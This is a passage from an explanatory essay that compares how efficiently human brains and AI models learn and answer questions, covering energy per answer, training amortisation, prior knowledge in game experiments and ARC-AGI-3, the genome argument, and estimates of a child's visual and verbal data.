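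Another objection is that people don't grow up in order to answer questions. A child eats for 20 years whether or not chatbots exist, so giving a question to a chatbot saves none of that food, and training the chatbot uses additional electricity. This defeats any claim that society would save energy by replacing human thinkers with AI. It doesn't affect Altman's other claim, that a trained model is now as energy-efficient per question as a person.

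### One answer and one minute of thought

Three 2025 estimates collected in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) support that claim for short questions: Google's 0.24 Wh for its median Gemini text prompt, Epoch's 0.3 Wh for a typical GPT-4o query, and Altman's 0.34 Wh. A 20-watt brain uses these amounts in 43, 54 and 61 seconds. Ostrovsky's July 2026 figure is higher, at about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The brain uses that much in 108 seconds, and the whole body in 22.

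Energy per answer also depends on how busy the server is. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, that is 35 gigabytes per token. Adolf estimates that reading this much data takes about 1.1 joules with an older type of data-centre memory. If the server writes for 32 users at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them, and each user's share drops to about 0.03 joules per token.

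A desktop computer with one user can't spread its energy use across many users' requests. Adolf calculates that a smaller model on a new Mac Studio uses up to 15 joules per token, so a 500-token answer takes up to about 2 Wh, which is what a brain uses in six minutes. With the same algorithm, a chatbot can therefore use more energy than a quick thinker when it runs on one machine and less when it runs on another.

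A chatbot response and a minute of brain activity use nearly the same energy, but the brain performs far more operations. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot response at roughly 10^14 FLOP. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 6×10^16 in a minute, 600 times as many. The chatbot still uses about as much energy because it performs far fewer operations per joule, partly because its chips spend most of their time waiting for data while generating text. The brain is also seeing, listening and controlling the body during that minute, so the factor of 600 doesn't cleanly compare the operations each uses to answer a question. Compared with a person, current models seem to perform many more operations while learning and fewer while answering.

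### Long reasoning and agents

Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a 500-token answer takes 0.34 Wh, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 34 Wh, assuming that the energy per token stays the same. A brain running on 20 W uses that much in an hour and 42 minutes, so a person who solves the problem faster than that uses less brain energy than the model uses. Over a 40-hour week, the brain uses 800 Wh, enough for the model to write more than a million tokens.

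Ostrovsky says that agents such as Claude Code use "substantially more energy" than chatbots because they read longer inputs, reason for longer and write more. The length of their tasks suggests how much they might use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Under Infobae's assumptions about racks and cooling, one GPU uses about 1,900 Wh in that time. If a person also took 40 minutes, their brain would use 13 Wh. About 146 agents would have to share each GPU for the energy used per agent to match the brain's, or 29 to match the whole body's.

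Some of those 40 minutes are probably spent waiting for web pages and programs, when the model needs no GPU, so many tasks can share the same hardware. But the example shows why a figure for a median chatbot question isn't enough to judge agents. Altman's claim holds for short answers from a busy data centre. For longer work, whether it holds depends on how many tokens the model writes and how long the person would have taken.

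### One training run, many uses

Amortising training means spreading the energy or computation it used over all the answers the model gives. Training Grok 4 took 310 GWh. If each answer takes 0.34 Wh, training would add as much energy per answer as running does after about 900 billion answers. Ostrovsky's counts of operations, 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^14 per response, give almost the same number, a trillion. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If each asked one question a day, a trillion answers would take nearly three years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

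This example shows when an AI model becomes more efficient than a person once learning is included. Suppose a person learns for 20 years and then answers questions for 40, working 2,000 hours a year and thinking for two minutes about each question. That makes 2.4 million answers in a career. Suppose also that the AI model's answers are equally good, which would need testing in practice. For the person, the table counts only the brain's energy.

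| Who answers | Number of answers | Learning, Wh per answer | Running, Wh per answer | Total, Wh per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2.4 million | 1.46 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| AI model, one career's work | 2.4 million | 129,000 | 0.34 | 129,000 |
| AI model, break-even | 173 billion | 1.79 | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| One person, if brains could be copied | 173 billion | 0.00002 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model breaks even after 173 billion answers, about as many as 72,000 people would give over their careers. If a billion users each asked one question a day, it would reach that number in under six months. Each of the 72,000 people would need 20 years of teaching, while the developer trains the model once and copies its parameters to as many chips as needed.

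The last row supposes that 72,000 copies of one educated brain could share a single upbringing, as copies of a model share one training run. The energy spent on learning would then be almost zero per answer, and each answer would take less than a third of the energy the model uses at break-even. The model would have to give about 950 billion answers to match that. Its advantage over ordinary people in the third row therefore comes from copying rather than from its learning algorithm. The algorithm is the same in the second row, where the model uses 60,000 times as much energy per answer as the person.

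Copying is possible because a digital chip stores parameters as numbers that another chip can load, whereas nobody can read out a brain's synapses and install them in another head. Books and schools partly substitute for copying, since a student can learn in a week what took a decade to discover, but every student still has to do the learning. Copying saves a great deal for anyone paying for answers. A better learning algorithm would instead save energy by reducing the 310 GWh itself.

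### Where learning ends and running begins

The worked example treats learning and running as separate stages, which suits AI models better than people. A lawyer of 50 knows more than she did at 25, and much of the difference comes from handling cases. Her brain's 20 watts powered the work and the learning together. Counting only her first 20 years of energy use as learning leaves out everything she learned on the job, but it also includes all the energy she used as a child to run around and watch television.

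An AI model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. GPT-6 Astra's training data stops at April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. To use later information, the model has to process it again each time it is relevant, which adds to the energy used in running the model, or the developer has to train a new version. The energy used to train the new version must then be spread over a new set of answers. A service that gave 100 billion answers a year and repeated a 310 GWh training run annually would use 3.1 Wh of training energy per answer, more than the person's total of 2.13 Wh.

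Developers can also use more compute in training so that a model needs less to run. Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per answer. Its developer finds that a model half the size performs equally well if it trains on much more text, which raises the training compute to 2×10^25 FLOP but halves the compute per answer. The reduction offsets the extra training compute after 200 billion answers. Someone who looked only at training compute would conclude that the smaller model learned half as efficiently, although its developer had chosen a different balance between training and running compute. Some of the compute in today's training runs may serve this purpose, in which case the comparison with 10^24 FLOP overstates how much a model needs in order to learn.

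Longer reasoning can also substitute for further training. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort, and its score on a combined index of knowledge, coding and science rose from 43 at the lowest setting to 57 at the highest. The amount of training was the same for all five scores. A statement that a model needed 10^27 FLOP to learn to a certain standard is therefore incomplete without the computation allowed per answer. Examiners control for this in people by setting a time limit.

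## Knowledge present before learning starts

Giving learners equal time doesn't equalise what they already know. Two people can take the same one-hour course and get different marks because one learns faster or because one read the textbook last year. Comparisons between brains and AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale. A brain's prior knowledge comes from evolution and years of living, while an AI system's comes from its designers and earlier training.

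### Four hypotheses or four thousand

Bayesian probability theory gives the idea of a prior an exact form. A learner starts with a set of hypotheses, which are possible explanations of what it will observe, and assigns a probability to each. These starting probabilities are its prior. After each observation it updates them by Bayes' rule:

probability afterwards ∝ probability before × how probable the hypothesis made the observation

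Suppose two learners, Ana and Ben, are trying to work out a hidden rule that sorts pictures into two piles. Ana starts with 4 hypotheses and Ben with 4,000, and each learner treats their own hypotheses as equally likely. Both lists include the true rule, and each new picture rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. Ana knows the rule after two pictures. Ben still has 1,000 hypotheses at that point and needs twelve pictures in total to get down to one.

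Ana needed a sixth of the data, although both learn by the same rule and apply it perfectly. Her shorter list saved her ten halvings, or ten bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The size of Ana's advantage also depends on the test. Suppose the pictures are ambiguous, so each one only doubles the odds of the true rule against each rival. To be 99% sure, Ana now needs 9 pictures and Ben needs 19. She still needs ten fewer than Ben, but he now needs about twice as many as she does, down from six times as many. A prior is worth a roughly fixed amount of evidence, so it matters most in short tests.

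It can also do harm. If the true rule isn't one of Ana's four, she will never find it, however many pictures she sees.

Ana may have been born with her short list, or she may have built it up by sorting thousands of pictures last year. If she built it up, those pictures are most of the data she learned from, and a fair count would include them along with the two new ones. If she was born with it, she has no earlier pictures to count. Adults in psychology experiments have both inborn and learned priors, and experimenters can rarely tell them apart.

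### Hiding what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much adults rely on prior knowledge by changing a small game so that parts of that knowledge no longer helped. In the original game, a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played a version with new textures, in which ladders and enemies no longer looked like ladders and enemies, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

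A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, needed about 4 million inputs for either version. By this count, people were about 1,300 times as sample-efficient as the agent in the first version and about 600 times in the second. Changing the game's appearance roughly halved the human advantage without changing how either the people or the agent learned.

The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to take a key to a door. The researchers told players nothing about the goal, and a different group of 120 people played each version. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

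| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, e.g. enemies look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
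| Objects appear as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues to objects are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised players' time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The two most general assumptions were among the most valuable. Plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to players' time, and adding decoys, which made it impossible to see where the objects were, added another 3.4. When things that looked alike no longer behaved alike, players took 2.9 minutes longer than with the disguised empty space alone.

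In the last version, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore be too low.

Masking might make a game harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested their learning agent on masked versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. Hiding objects, their meanings or what a player can do with them made no significant difference to the agent, but hiding visual similarity nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image and therefore treats similar-looking things alike. The agent therefore also had a prior, which its designers supplied through the network's design.

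The experiment shows that visual priors made people about eleven times faster at this game, but not how good their learning rule is. With the visual cues hidden, people needed 20 minutes, or 60,000 inputs at the small game's rate of about 3,000 a minute. The agent needed 4 million for an easier game, more than sixty times as many. A better learning rule might explain that gap, but these players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves you left and that games have goals.

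The experiment by Dubey and colleagues also doesn't separate inherited from acquired priors. They note that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. That order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge helped the players. Early appearance suggests that knowledge is inherited, but a two-month-old could also have learned it from two months of visual experience.

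Prior knowledge can also hold players back when it is wrong for the game. In another game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Giving a machine the players' knowledge

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and built human-like knowledge into a machine. Their agent, EMPA, receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret pixels. It also starts with the built-in assumption that a game consists of kinds of object, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing.

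With ten kinds of object, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6×10^37 different games. The agent starts by treating them all as equally probable and updates by Bayes' rule, as Ana and Ben do. This prior is stronger than it may sound, because 125 observations that each ruled out half the remaining games would be enough to identify one. A single collision between two kinds of object can eliminate every game in which that pair would have behaved differently. EMPA speeds up learning by seeking contact between objects it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating what would happen next.

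The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, drawn as coloured blocks so that nothing looked like a key or a monster. They scored learning efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a standard learning agent without the built-in knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

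In Bait, a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA and the median person solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and never solved the rest.

Tsividis and colleagues describe a potential thousandfold gain from human-like abilities. But EMPA differs from DDQN in its learning rule, planning and prior, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each. Versions of EMPA with the same description of objects but weaker exploration or planning failed to win many of the games, about as often as DDQN did, so the knowledge was useful only to an agent that could plan with it.

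EMPA also doesn't show which learning rule people use, because a different rule combined with a different prior could produce the same learning speed. People had to find the objects on the screen themselves, which EMPA didn't, but they knew that games usually have only one way to win, whereas EMPA sometimes kept looking for others. Tsividis and colleagues say that the origin of people's prior knowledge remains an open question.

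### Rating a learner relative to its prior

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles discussed below, proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for these differences. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited priors or training data can make a system highly skilled at almost any task even if it can do nothing else.

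The picture-sorting example shows how such a correction works. Suppose Ana is careless and ignores every second picture. She now needs four pictures, which is still a third of what Ben needs. But with four hypotheses she had only two bits to learn, so she gained half a bit per picture, while Ben gained about one. Ben therefore has the better learning rule, even though Ana finished first.

Nobody can do this calculation for a person, because nobody can list the hypotheses a person starts with. Chollet recommends testing AI systems on tasks that rely on priors similar to people's, so that there is less to correct for.

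*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with a title nearly identical to his, doubts that his definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one sign of it. Comparing learning rules requires only this weaker claim.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation has tried to put the definition into practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its newest test, a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, the games use only what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures.

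The score depends on the number of actions a player takes on first meeting a game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those games that at least two of them completed. For each level it ranks the people who finished by how few actions they took, and uses a person near the middle of the ranking as the baseline. An AI system's score for a level is then:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

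If the person needed 10 actions and the AI system needed 100, the system gets 1% for that level, because the ratio of the two counts is squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an average reduction of 51.7% per level.

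The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize reports the results separately because they measure different things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features also tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra. The number of actions needed to learn a game therefore depends on how the system manages its memory as well as on what is in its parameters.

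In this count, an action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning steps and calls to other software don't count, so a system can reason for any length of time before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game. More reasoning can lower the cost of a run. With the Standard harness, Astra's total cost fell from $48,090 at medium reasoning effort to $26,098 at maximum effort because it needed fewer moves.

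The count also leaves out everything before the first move, so ARC-AGI-3 compares Astra and people only on what they do during the game. Astra's training took nearly 10^27 FLOP by the estimate given earlier, while the usual estimate for a human upbringing is 10^24. People typically spent 7.4 minutes on a game, which at 10^15 FLOP/s is less than a millionth of their lifetime learning compute.

Restricting the games to core knowledge limits what a player needs to know, but a model may still have practised on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that this happened with the foundation's earlier tests. When Google's Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, it correctly used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The foundation now keeps 110 of its 135 games private and has deliberately made them different from the public ones.

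Astra's result is strong evidence that a trained model can learn a small, unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. This matters for older claims that people learn new tasks from far less experience than machines. Those claims were mostly about agents that started with almost no knowledge. The result is weak evidence about whose learning rule is better, because Astra's acquired prior was enormous and the score isn't adjusted for it.

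### Whether the grids favour people

The puzzles may also favour people because they are visual. A person sees a grid as a picture, while a language model may receive it as rows of numbers and have to work out which cells are neighbours. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) tested how much visual assumptions matter on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the series, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. The paper started with a vision network of 18 million parameters and added assumptions suited to images one at a time, which together raised the network's accuracy by 27.7 percentage points. Since visual assumptions helped the network this much, a person's whole visual system probably provides a considerable head start.

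Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) makes a similar claim for a 75-million-parameter model that preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids. According to the company, a single chip did all of the training and then produced the answers in slightly more than four hours. At about 10^15 FLOP/s, that is at most roughly 10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a leading language model takes. The model only does ARC puzzles, it learned from ARC examples, and the score is on public puzzles.

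*DiG-bench* (2026) removed the pictures from five public ARC-AGI-3 games by rewriting them as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test at launch, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in number of steps. The comparison is imperfect because some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text. The public games are also easier than the private ones used for the official score.

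The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception holds models back. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. That shows the model could get the information it needed from the grid. But the harness let the model write programs to extract and transform what it had seen, which may be the help that a system with poor perception needs. On another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness, so perception can't be the only obstacle that a harness might remove.

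Visual priors probably explain part of the early human lead on these tests. That advantage could be overcome, since Astra later matched people on the original grids.

### The genome argument

If priors matter so much, a brain's fast learning might come mostly from what it inherits. A popular argument says that this is impossible because the genome is too small. It runs as follows:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
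2. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 to 125 terabytes, at least 16,000 times what the genome can hold.
3. The genome therefore can't contain a table of synapse strengths, in the way that a file contains a trained network's parameters.
4. Whatever the synapses store beyond the genome's capacity must come from experience.
5. A newborn therefore starts with next to nothing, and the brain's fast learning must be due to a superior learning rule.

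The first three steps are sound. If anything, 750 megabytes is generous, since much of the genome is repetitive and the genome also encodes the liver and the immune system. The fertilised egg passes on molecular machinery as well as DNA, but nobody has found anything in the egg that resembles a table of synapse strengths. A child can't inherit English vocabulary and has to learn it.

The fourth step holds only on a careful reading. A short rule, such as "connect neighbouring cells in the eye to neighbouring cells in the brain", can set millions of synapses. The resulting circuits work before any experience has shaped them, even though the genome doesn't specify each connection. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth.

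The fifth step doesn't follow, because the number of bits in a prior is a poor guide to its value. About ten bits of good advice could cut Ben's list from 4,000 hypotheses to 4. A programmer can write a convolutional network's assumption that similar things behave alike in a few lines, yet Dubey and colleagues' agent needed nearly twice as many inputs when that assumption no longer helped in the game.

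The genome's 750 megabytes are ample room to specify an architecture (which brain regions connect to which), a learning rule (how a synapse changes after use) and rewards (what an infant finds pleasant, painful or interesting). The rewards also influence which experiences a child seeks out, and hence what data the child learns from. The genome is more like the code that defines a language model and its training procedure than like the trained parameters. That code can fit in well under one megabyte, while the parameters may take up a million times as much.

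The genome argument rules out one explanation of human learning, that people are born with something like a pretrained network's knowledge. We can't use it to determine how much of the remaining advantage comes from a good learning rule and how much from well-chosen architecture and rewards, because the genome's 750 megabytes could contain all three.

### What a short prior can cost to find

A prior's size is separate from the amount of search needed to discover it, so a small prior can take an extremely long search to find. A six-digit safe code, for example, takes only about 20 bits to store. Guessing it takes half a million attempts on average, while someone who finds it written down doesn't need to guess at all. Each extra digit adds only about 3.3 bits to the code but multiplies the number of guesses by ten.

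Cotra's report, the source of the lifetime anchor, also estimates how much computation evolution's search took. Her evolution anchor assumes that producing transformative AI takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. She multiplied roughly a billion years, on the order of 10^16 seconds, by about 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny. The result is about 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^17 times the computation in a human upbringing and 10^14 times the estimate for Astra's training.

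This estimate covers the computation used in one very wasteful kind of search. Evolution selected among random changes for survival, not specifically for learning ability. Engineers can search more efficiently because they can work out which change to a network would reduce its errors and copy ideas from one project to another. In another respect, the estimate is too low because it counts only activity in nervous systems. Developers who wanted to repeat the search on computers would also have to simulate bodies and the world around them.

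If evolution's 10^41 FLOP count toward the compute used in human learning, they should count toward AI's as well, because evolved people designed Astra and wrote most of the text it learned from. Altman's remark about human evolution could lead us to count them only for people. Divided among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, they come to 10^30 FLOP each, so a person would take a thousand times as much compute to train as Astra.

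### How to account for an inherited prior

A rating of a learning rule must exclude the effect of the inherited prior. The cleanest way to do this is to give both learners the same prior. If their priors differ, the comparison should cover only what each learner gained from its experience. The data and computation that produced an acquired prior, however, should count toward the learner's total.

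An estimate of how much AI software could improve should include the benefit of the inherited prior. An architecture, a set of rewards or a built-in notion of objects is software that developers can use, whether it came from a genome or a programmer. A developer who combined careless Ana's better prior with Ben's better rule would have a learner that needs two pictures, compared with four for Ana and twelve for Ben.

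It also matters how hard the prior is to obtain. Developers can sometimes write one by hand, as Tsividis and colleagues did with objects and goals. They can also let a model acquire one through pretraining, or search for better architectures automatically. Copying the brain's prior is difficult because nobody knows how to read a learning rule out of the human genome. Anyone can download the sequence, but its effects depend on how cells develop into a brain, so neuroscientists have to work backwards from the developed brain.

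Whether a prior is worth acquiring depends on how often it gets used. Suppose Ben has to sort 10,000 pictures to discover which four hypotheses are worth considering. The short list saves him ten pictures on each later task, so he needs 1,000 tasks to make up for the pictures he sorted. If he has only one puzzle to solve, he should keep his 4,000 hypotheses and look at twelve pictures.

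## How much data a person receives

Ana and Ben's data are easy to count because they learn only from the pictures in front of them. People learn from everything they see, hear, touch and read, so the count depends on which of these it includes. A recent language model receives about 300,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old. If the count includes the signals from the child's eyes, the child may have received more data than the model.

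### Words heard and read

The most common estimate for a child is 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. It is based on a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, which *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) summarises as 2 million to 7 million words a year. Over 13 years that is 26 million to 91 million words, so 100 million rounds up from the top of the range. According to an essay on the forum LessWrong, the study only covered children up to the age of four. The estimate for a 13-year-old therefore assumes that schoolchildren hear words at the same rate as toddlers.

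Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a wider range, from about 100,000 words a month for children in homes with little talk to about a million. At those rates, a 20-year-old would have heard between 30 million and 200 million words, and a keen reader could reach 400 million by adding two or three books a week. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour and also arrives at about 200 million by adulthood.

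The LessWrong essay lists open models trained on 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, 40 trillion tokens is 30 trillion words, or 300,000 times the 100 million words a child receives. Using Frank's highest and lowest estimates for a 20-year-old, the ratio would range from 75,000 to a million. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures, 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 100 million words for a 13-year-old, imply five.

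Frank points out that even a child who hears much less language than others can reason about new tasks, such as learning the rules of a board game at school. A tenfold difference in words within the human range therefore doesn't decide whether someone acquires general reasoning.

### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argued in 2024 that counting words misses most of a child's data. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces his calculation. The two optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain, have about a million fibres each, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second. For a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, that gives:

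2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15×10^15 bytes

A training corpus of 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes each, comes to 2×10^13 bytes. The four-year-old has therefore received about 57 times as much data as the language model, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the corpus.

Ten bytes is 80 bits, which is probably too high for one fibre. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured the rate by showing films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recording the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times so that they could identify noise as any change in a cell's response between showings. After subtracting the noise, they found average rates of 6 to 13 bits per second per cell, depending on its type, and about 875,000 bits per second for the whole retina.

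A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so it would send nearly 9 million bits per second, which Live Science rounded to 10 million. That is about 10 bits per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Firing rates help to explain the difference. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a fibre can carry about 100 bits per second when strong stimulation makes it fire 50 times a second. LeCun's 80 bits is close to that maximum, but the cells Koch and colleagues studied fired only 3 to 8 times a second on average.

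The lower figure is also uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* collects studies of guinea pigs and rabbits in which measured rates range from about 2 to 21 bits per second. Koch and colleagues also treated every cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells partly send the same information, so the true total is lower than their sum.

LeCun now seems to use a smaller estimate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his more recent version, in which the child's vision and all the text on the internet each come to about 10^14 bytes. That would be roughly one byte per fibre per second, and it eliminates the child's 57-fold lead.

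The LessWrong essay extends the calculation to age 12 and changes one assumption at a time. For the rows based on Koch and colleagues, it counts two eyes as 1.2 eyes, because both see much the same scene.

| Visual data | Text data | Age | Visual data ÷ text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: 80 bits per second per fibre | 10^13 tokens, 16 bits each | 4 | 57 |
| LeCun: 80 bits per second per fibre | 10^13 tokens, 16 bits each | 12 | 170 |
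| LeCun: 80 bits per second per fibre | 4×10^13 tokens, 16 bits each | 12 | 43 |
| Koch and colleagues: 10 bits per second per fibre | 4×10^13 tokens, 16 bits each | 12 | 4 |
| Koch and colleagues: 10 bits per second per fibre | 4×10^13 tokens, 4 bits each | 12 | 15 |

A computer needs 16 bits to store a token, but a token holds an estimated four bits of information, assuming that it has four characters and that each adds about one bit to what a reader could have guessed. The row with the ratio of 4 compares information from the eye with storage space for text, so the last row is more consistent. Byrnes notes that all these rows leave out the images that leading models also train on. Including them would lower the ratios, and he guesses that they add a lot of data.

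### Raw bits, non-redundant bits and relevant bits

Suppose a child looks at a parked car for ten minutes. A raw video of the scene might take up a gigabyte. Most of that data is redundant because each frame is nearly identical to the one before, so a good compression program could reduce the file to little more than the size of one frame. If the child is learning the word "car", the relevant information may be a few bits, enough to identify which of several familiar kinds of object the word refers to.

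Zheng and Meister estimate the relevant rate for many human activities. A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. A record holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving memorised one of 2^65 possible arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Most of the activities in their survey fall between 5 and 50 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, these rates include only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key the typist presses, but not how hard.

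The senses, by contrast, take in about 10^9 bits per second, a hundred million times as much. A comparison with text therefore depends heavily on where along the path from eye to action one counts the bits. The next table uses the LessWrong essay's figures of 200 million waking seconds by age 12 and 1.6×10^14 bits of information in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. The rate for the visual cortex comes from *The restless brain*, which estimates that only 10^4 bits per second reach the layer that receives visual signals.

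| Where the bits are counted | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cells in the eye | 10^9 | 2×10^17 | 1,250 times as much |
| Optic nerves | 1.2×10^7 | 2.4×10^15 | 15 times as much |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 2×10^12 | 80 times less |
| Behaviour | 10 | 2×10^9 | 80,000 times less |

The last row is unfair to people because it filters their data for relevance but leaves the text unfiltered, even though most of the web is also irrelevant to any given task. But the row shows why word counts deserve attention. At five characters a word and one bit per character, a child's 100 million words carry 5×10^8 bits, a quarter of everything a 12-year-old could have taken in at 10 bits per second.

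Zheng and Meister go further and use 10 bits per second as a limit on learning. Someone who absorbed information at the pace of a memory champion, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They answer the objection that people learn unconsciously from far more than this by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world where most edges were within 20 degrees of vertical. Zheng and Meister calculate that this amounts to roughly 2 bits of learning.

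That answer is an upper limit on how much a learner keeps, which can be far less than the data it needs. Ana had only two bits to learn but needed nine pictures when the pictures were ambiguous. A kitten may also have to see thousands of edges before its brain can settle on a two-bit change. Even if four gigabytes is a fair estimate of what a person knows at the end of a long life, it is a poor guide to how much experience they needed to learn it.

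Removing redundancy doesn't give the right count either. LeCun defends video by arguing that a network needs redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its input from another. White noise, such as the static on an untuned television, has no redundancy and so carries the most bits per second, but a network can't learn anything from it because no part helps predict any other.

### People who cannot see or hear

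The amount people see probably doesn't explain why they need few words. Byrnes points out that people born blind don't seem to need many more words or end up less intelligent. He recalls that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he says he didn't double-check the figure. Yet blind and deafblind people are about as capable as everyone else, except at tasks that require the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

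Neither cites a study, but developmental research supports them well on blindness. Blind toddlers tend to start talking some months later than sighted ones, but they later speak fluently and do well in school and in professions that don't require sight. The evidence on deafblindness is weaker because few people are born deafblind, and many of those who are have a condition that also affects the brain or other organs. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind writer, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

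Evidence from deaf children suggests that language matters more than the volume of sensory data. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language on roughly the same schedule as hearing children learn speech. Those who aren't exposed to a language they can perceive until late childhood often have lasting trouble with grammar, even though they have received millions of bits per second through their eyes throughout. Patel's count should therefore include signs, which a deaf child in a signing family sees all day.

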